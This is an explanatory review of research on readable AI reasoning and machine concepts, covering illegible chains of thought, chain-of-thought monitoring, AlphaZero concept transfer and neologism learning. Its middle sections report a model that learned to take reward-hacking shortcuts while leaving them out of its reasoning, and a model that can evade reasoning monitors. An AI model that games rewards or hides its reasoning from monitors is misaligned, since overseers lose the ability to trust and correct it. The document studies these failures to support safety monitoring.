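In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models difficult science questions and had another model grade how readable their reasoning was. Three open reasoning models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to clear English for the answer. Claude models' reasoning was much more readable. In one case, R1 started counting the possible products of a chemical reaction in plain English, later wrote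 that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D", and ended with a string of unrelated words followed by the number 2.

Schoen and colleagues had published examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 in the same year. One passage reads "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Other odd words are easier to interpret. The model repeatedly used "watchers" for the people overseeing it, and a reader of several of these texts could work out the meaning from context.

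The evidence about R1 needs a large correction. Jose paid a hosting company for access to the model. When the same 100 questions went through a different host, none of the reasoning scored in the gibberish range for readability, compared with about a fifth before, and the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 41%. The first host had probably set the model up badly. Jose has since accepted that this contaminated the results, though those for QwQ may be less affected. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. Such a judge may mark down reasoning that is merely terse or hard to follow.

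### Compressed meaning, habit or noise

If the odd passages are real, they might be a private code. They might instead be a habit left over from training, because reinforcement learning makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, including tokens that did nothing or only prompted the model to take its next useful step. Or they might be noise from an unstable training run, with no function.

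Jose tested whether the illegible passages matter by cutting off QwQ's reasoning where it first became illegible and making the model answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%. This seems to rule out the passages being pure noise, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later and any work the model had yet to do. A fairer test would remove only the gibberish or replace it with harmless text of equal length. Another option is to reword it. In an earlier experiment, training models on paraphrased reasoning lowered performance by only about 3% to 4%, which suggests that ordinary reasoning depends mainly on the words' shared meaning, but that experiment did not test gibberish.

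If illegible reasoning were a private code that worked better than English, less readable attempts should succeed more often. Jose had QwQ answer each question 100 times and found almost no correlation between readability and success (0.06). In another test, QwQ was given complete chains of thought written in advance. The less readable ones led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after correcting for length. These results are evidence against a code that works better than English, but not against one that works equally well. Jose favours the explanation that the illegible text is a leftover habit.

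Training experiments in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* show how such words could survive. The experiments trained smaller R1-derived models on mathematics, and several of these models combined high accuracy with nonsensical tokens, especially at a high sampling temperature, which makes a model pick improbable tokens more often. At a high temperature, some strange words will occur in successful attempts by chance, and a reward based only on the answer does not discourage them.

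Nobody has shown that a passage of this gibberish has a definite translation. A proposed meaning for "illusions" would have to pass the same tests as a proposed translation in the picture game.

### Readable text that leaves out the shortcut

Clear English can be less informative than an odd phrase if it omits what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google. The company was penalising a model for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn the reward without properly doing the task. By mistake, the penalty was also based on the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

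According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts before training, of which 11 were silent and 89 mentioned. If the total rose by 26% to 126, about 46 would be silent and 80 mentioned. Someone who relied on the reasoning would see a fall from 89 to 80 and conclude that training was working, even though the total had risen. Google could notice the difference because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as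 often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run.

A reader could have understood every sentence this model wrote. The remaining translation problem is to identify what the model left out, and nothing in the text shows where the omissions are.

Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training a model only on its final output can still make its reasoning look safer than its behaviour. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer reinforces both. The paper's two proposed countermeasures reduced the problem.

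### What developers do to keep reasoning readable

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026, still reasons in readable text by default. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the programs that monitor this reasoning. It also quotes Google's appeal to other developers to preserve "reasoning transparency". Google calls this monitoring one of its most effective techniques for controlling its models.

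OpenAI also monitors its agents' reasoning, as one safeguard among several. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, the company argues that this monitoring is more reliable because current models have limited control over their reasoning. A model with more control could keep signs of misbehaviour out of it. The paper *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) measured this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time, and models generally followed such instructions less well in their reasoning than in their answers.

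The test measures whether a model can change its reasoning on request. In Google's accident, nobody asked the model not to mention its shortcuts, but it learned to leave them out during training. A low score is therefore reassuring about a model that tries to hide something on a particular occasion, but it is little evidence about habits that training has already formed.

Some models also have much more control over their reasoning than others. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it then does worse on hard tasks. This offers some protection, since hiding reasoning hurts performance most on the tasks that need the most reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher on control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model,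 because the test did not yet exist.

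## New words for machine concepts

All the translations so far used existing human words. A machine may also use a concept that no human word fits, the ontology mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes such concepts as underexplored. People might still learn such a concept from examples, or coin a word for it and then try to find out what the word means.

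### Chess ideas taught by example

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for concepts that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

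They represented each concept as a vector *v* with as many numbers as the activations of one layer. To find it, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rated worse. If *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and a worse one, *v* should satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*,

so that more of the concept is present throughout the preferred line. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Many vectors may satisfy this, and the method favours one in which most of the numbers are zero. Suppose activations had three numbers, and were (5, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (3, 1, 4) in the worse one after one move, then (6, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 1) after two. The vector (1, 0, 0) would work, because the first number is higher in the preferred line both times. The calculation uses no human labels.

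The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

- *Is the concept teachable?* They collected other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's line from worse ones. Some of these served as lessons for an earlier version of the network, which had chosen AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time, and the rest served as a test. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
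- *Is it new?* They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and measured how well each set of activations could rebuild the vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently did better, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

A concept that passes the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, though a human may still have thought of it.

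The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
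| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives 6 points for the fourth player, apparently because its calculation doesn't account for the missing puzzle.) Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but 13 results with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

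The study had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts. The players had just studied a dozen or more positions in which the natural move was often wrong, and this may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

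A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker network, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. But those examples also improved the network's moves in random positions, so even in that test some of the benefit was general.

The grandmasters never saw a name or description for any concept. They knew the rules AlphaZero played by and could see the same board, so a few positions with the right moves could teach them a concept, and new positions could test whether they had learned it.

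The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words. In a puzzle for one concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. With that pawn moved, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Another puzzle for this concept involved a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but say it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

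### Adding a word to a frozen model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need neologisms, or new words, to discuss machines' concepts with them, partly because familiar words mislead. For example, researchers once found a single number in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Calling the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

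They propose adding the word to a language model's own vocabulary. It gets a new embedding *E*_w, and the researchers use it in ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ~w answer." For each request *x* they supply a preferred response *y*_c, which shows the concept, and a rejected one *y*_r, which does not. Training then adjusts only the embedding, to minimise

E[ *L*(*x*, *y*_c, *y*_r) ],

where the loss *L* is low when the model favours the preferred response. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

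In one experiment, researchers tried to capture one of a model's own concepts in a new word. They had Gemma, a small open model from Google, answer each question several times and score its own answers, then trained the word good_M on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely good_M" ones, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good_M" ones. When asked for an extremely not good_M tiramisu recipe, it refused, mentioning hazardous ingredients. Refusals had often been among Gemma's lowest-scoring answers, so the word revealed part of what the model rated as bad.

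### Putting the definition in the word's place

People can ask the model what a new word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with seven words trained on another version of Gemma. They asked the model for synonyms and also asked it twelve questions, such as what kind of responses the word described. Gemini, a stronger model, condensed the answers into a single instruction.

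Since the model might have made all this up, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the answers stayed similar. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

(result − ordinary answers) / (training examples − ordinary answers).

For instance, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. Asking for a "statement" answer reduced the length to 7.0 sentences, which closed 86% of the gap.

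| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the descriptions worked about as well as the words. But this test only checks whether a description has the same effect on the model's behavior as the word, and it uses a single measure. The training examples for the "wrong answers" word contained factual errors, while its description also included an instruction to write random strings of characters. Both make an answer wrong, so the description could score 127% without meaning the same thing as the word. Gemini may also have worked out some concepts from how Gemma behaved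 while answering the questions. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma often used in its replies.

### Synonyms that only machines recognise

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same phrase, Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because the words cause the same behaviour in models, although people see no relation between them.

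Gemma confabulated its explanation of the connection. It wrongly defined the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and from that definition produced "lack", a synonym that worked.

"Lack" may be less alien than the term suggests. A person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that it should leave something out, and a test with human readers could show how many would. "Record", another odd word that Gemma suggested, did not change the length of its answers, though.

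Some of the other synonyms probably reflected the word each new embedding started from, rather than what training added. Each embedding began as a copy of the one for either "accurate" or "single". For the short-answer word, which started from "accurate", Gemma produced "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word that increased the use of "like", which started from "single", it produced "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap.

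In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B, an open model, a new word for answers suited to young children. The model sometimes described the word using made-up words of its own, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. The researchers suspect that the model was trying to write the new word itself, which had rarely or never appeared in the answers it was trained on.

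### Using a word without understanding it

Someone can use good_M to get higher-scoring answers without knowing what makes them better. Hewitt and colleagues concede in their original argument that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They count a word as successful if it lets people communicate something useful, for example by asking for answers that are good_M but short.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designating a representation from interpreting it, and treats the gap between the two as a basic feature of the subject. Researchers could locate a representation, alter it and predict the effects, and still be unable to say what it represents.

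Even the model may be unable to use the word as a name for the concept. In a pilot study for *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained new words on two small Qwen models. A word passed if the model could use it to tell answers that showed the concept from answers that did not, and if the model's comparisons of two answers were reasonably consistent when their order changed. Words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ~w answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training setting.

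Words passed the test for every model and concept when training also included questions such as "Does this contain ~w?" and "Which of these contains more ~w?" This is unsurprising, because the test used similar questions. The failures matter more for plug-in evaluation, because the seven words in the follow-up study were also trained only on requests. A model's description of such a word may not come from an ability to recognise the concept.

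### What a definition leaves out

A new word has to be defined with existing words, which may not capture what is new about the concept. Schut and colleagues give this as a reason not to judge a concept's novelty by its verbal description, since any description will resemble ideas that people already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description in existing language may be able to express any concept if it is long enough, but argue that it could be too cumbersome to use. People who had no word for "house" could describe one every time, but they could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

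Most of the experiments cannot settle this, because their concepts came from English instructions. To produce training examples for short answers, for instance, the researchers told a model to be as concise as possible, so an English description already existed. Park and colleagues compared their new words with the original English instructions. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%.

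A harder case in the follow-up study was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. No ordinary English phrase describes what such answers have in common. Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt. The word therefore conveyed something that the five examples did not, but people using it would still not know what that was.

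Models can also get more from a familiar word than from its definition. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) tested several open models on XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. After three examples, adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding the definition. For XNOR, the opposite operation, neither helped. "XOR" is about 15 times more common in text than "XNOR", so the name probably helped because the models had seen it used many times.

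*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested chess explanations in existing words by checking whether the motif they described carried over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly poorly and often just commented on surface features of the board. Having the models look for properties that appeared after one move but not after the alternative nearly tripled the average score. Existing words can evidently convey more about an engine's play than a model's first attempt suggests. The score does not show whether those words can convey everything, or whether a grandmaster would learn more from the explanations than from the positions alone.

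### Too many concepts to learn

Even if people can learn some machine concepts, there may be far too many to learn them all. Pierucci and colleagues point out that if activations could take any value, there would be more possible distinctions between them than finite descriptions. Finite texts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many ways of dividing up a continuous space to number them like this.

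Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every distinction has a finite description, but it is usually too long to be useful. Ten units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to sort these states into two labelled groups. For most of them, no description is much shorter than a list of which group each state belongs to. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that how many of these distinctions a trained model uses is an empirical question.

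Hewitt and colleagues want new words for only some distinctions. They consider a word useful if it is general enough to apply in many situations, specific enough to be informative, and close enough to what people already know for them to learn it. The AlphaZero filters made a similar selection, keeping fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidate concepts. Even so, each world champion had time for only three or four.

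People would also need fewer words if they could combine them, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Berthon and colleagues found that models could use separately trained words together without further training. When Park and colleagues asked for an answer that was both short and child-friendly, the score for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. In the study with seven words, requests that combined two of them closed 52% of the gap on average, and 76% after training with more varied phrasing.

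It would help to know which missing concepts are worth learning. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for cases where a concept missing from the human list makes the relations among the listed ones contradictory. They detected such contradictions in the representations of language and image models. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model rearranged its other concepts and brought human and machine reasoning closer. A definition of the new concept written in the old terms might not convey that rearrangement.
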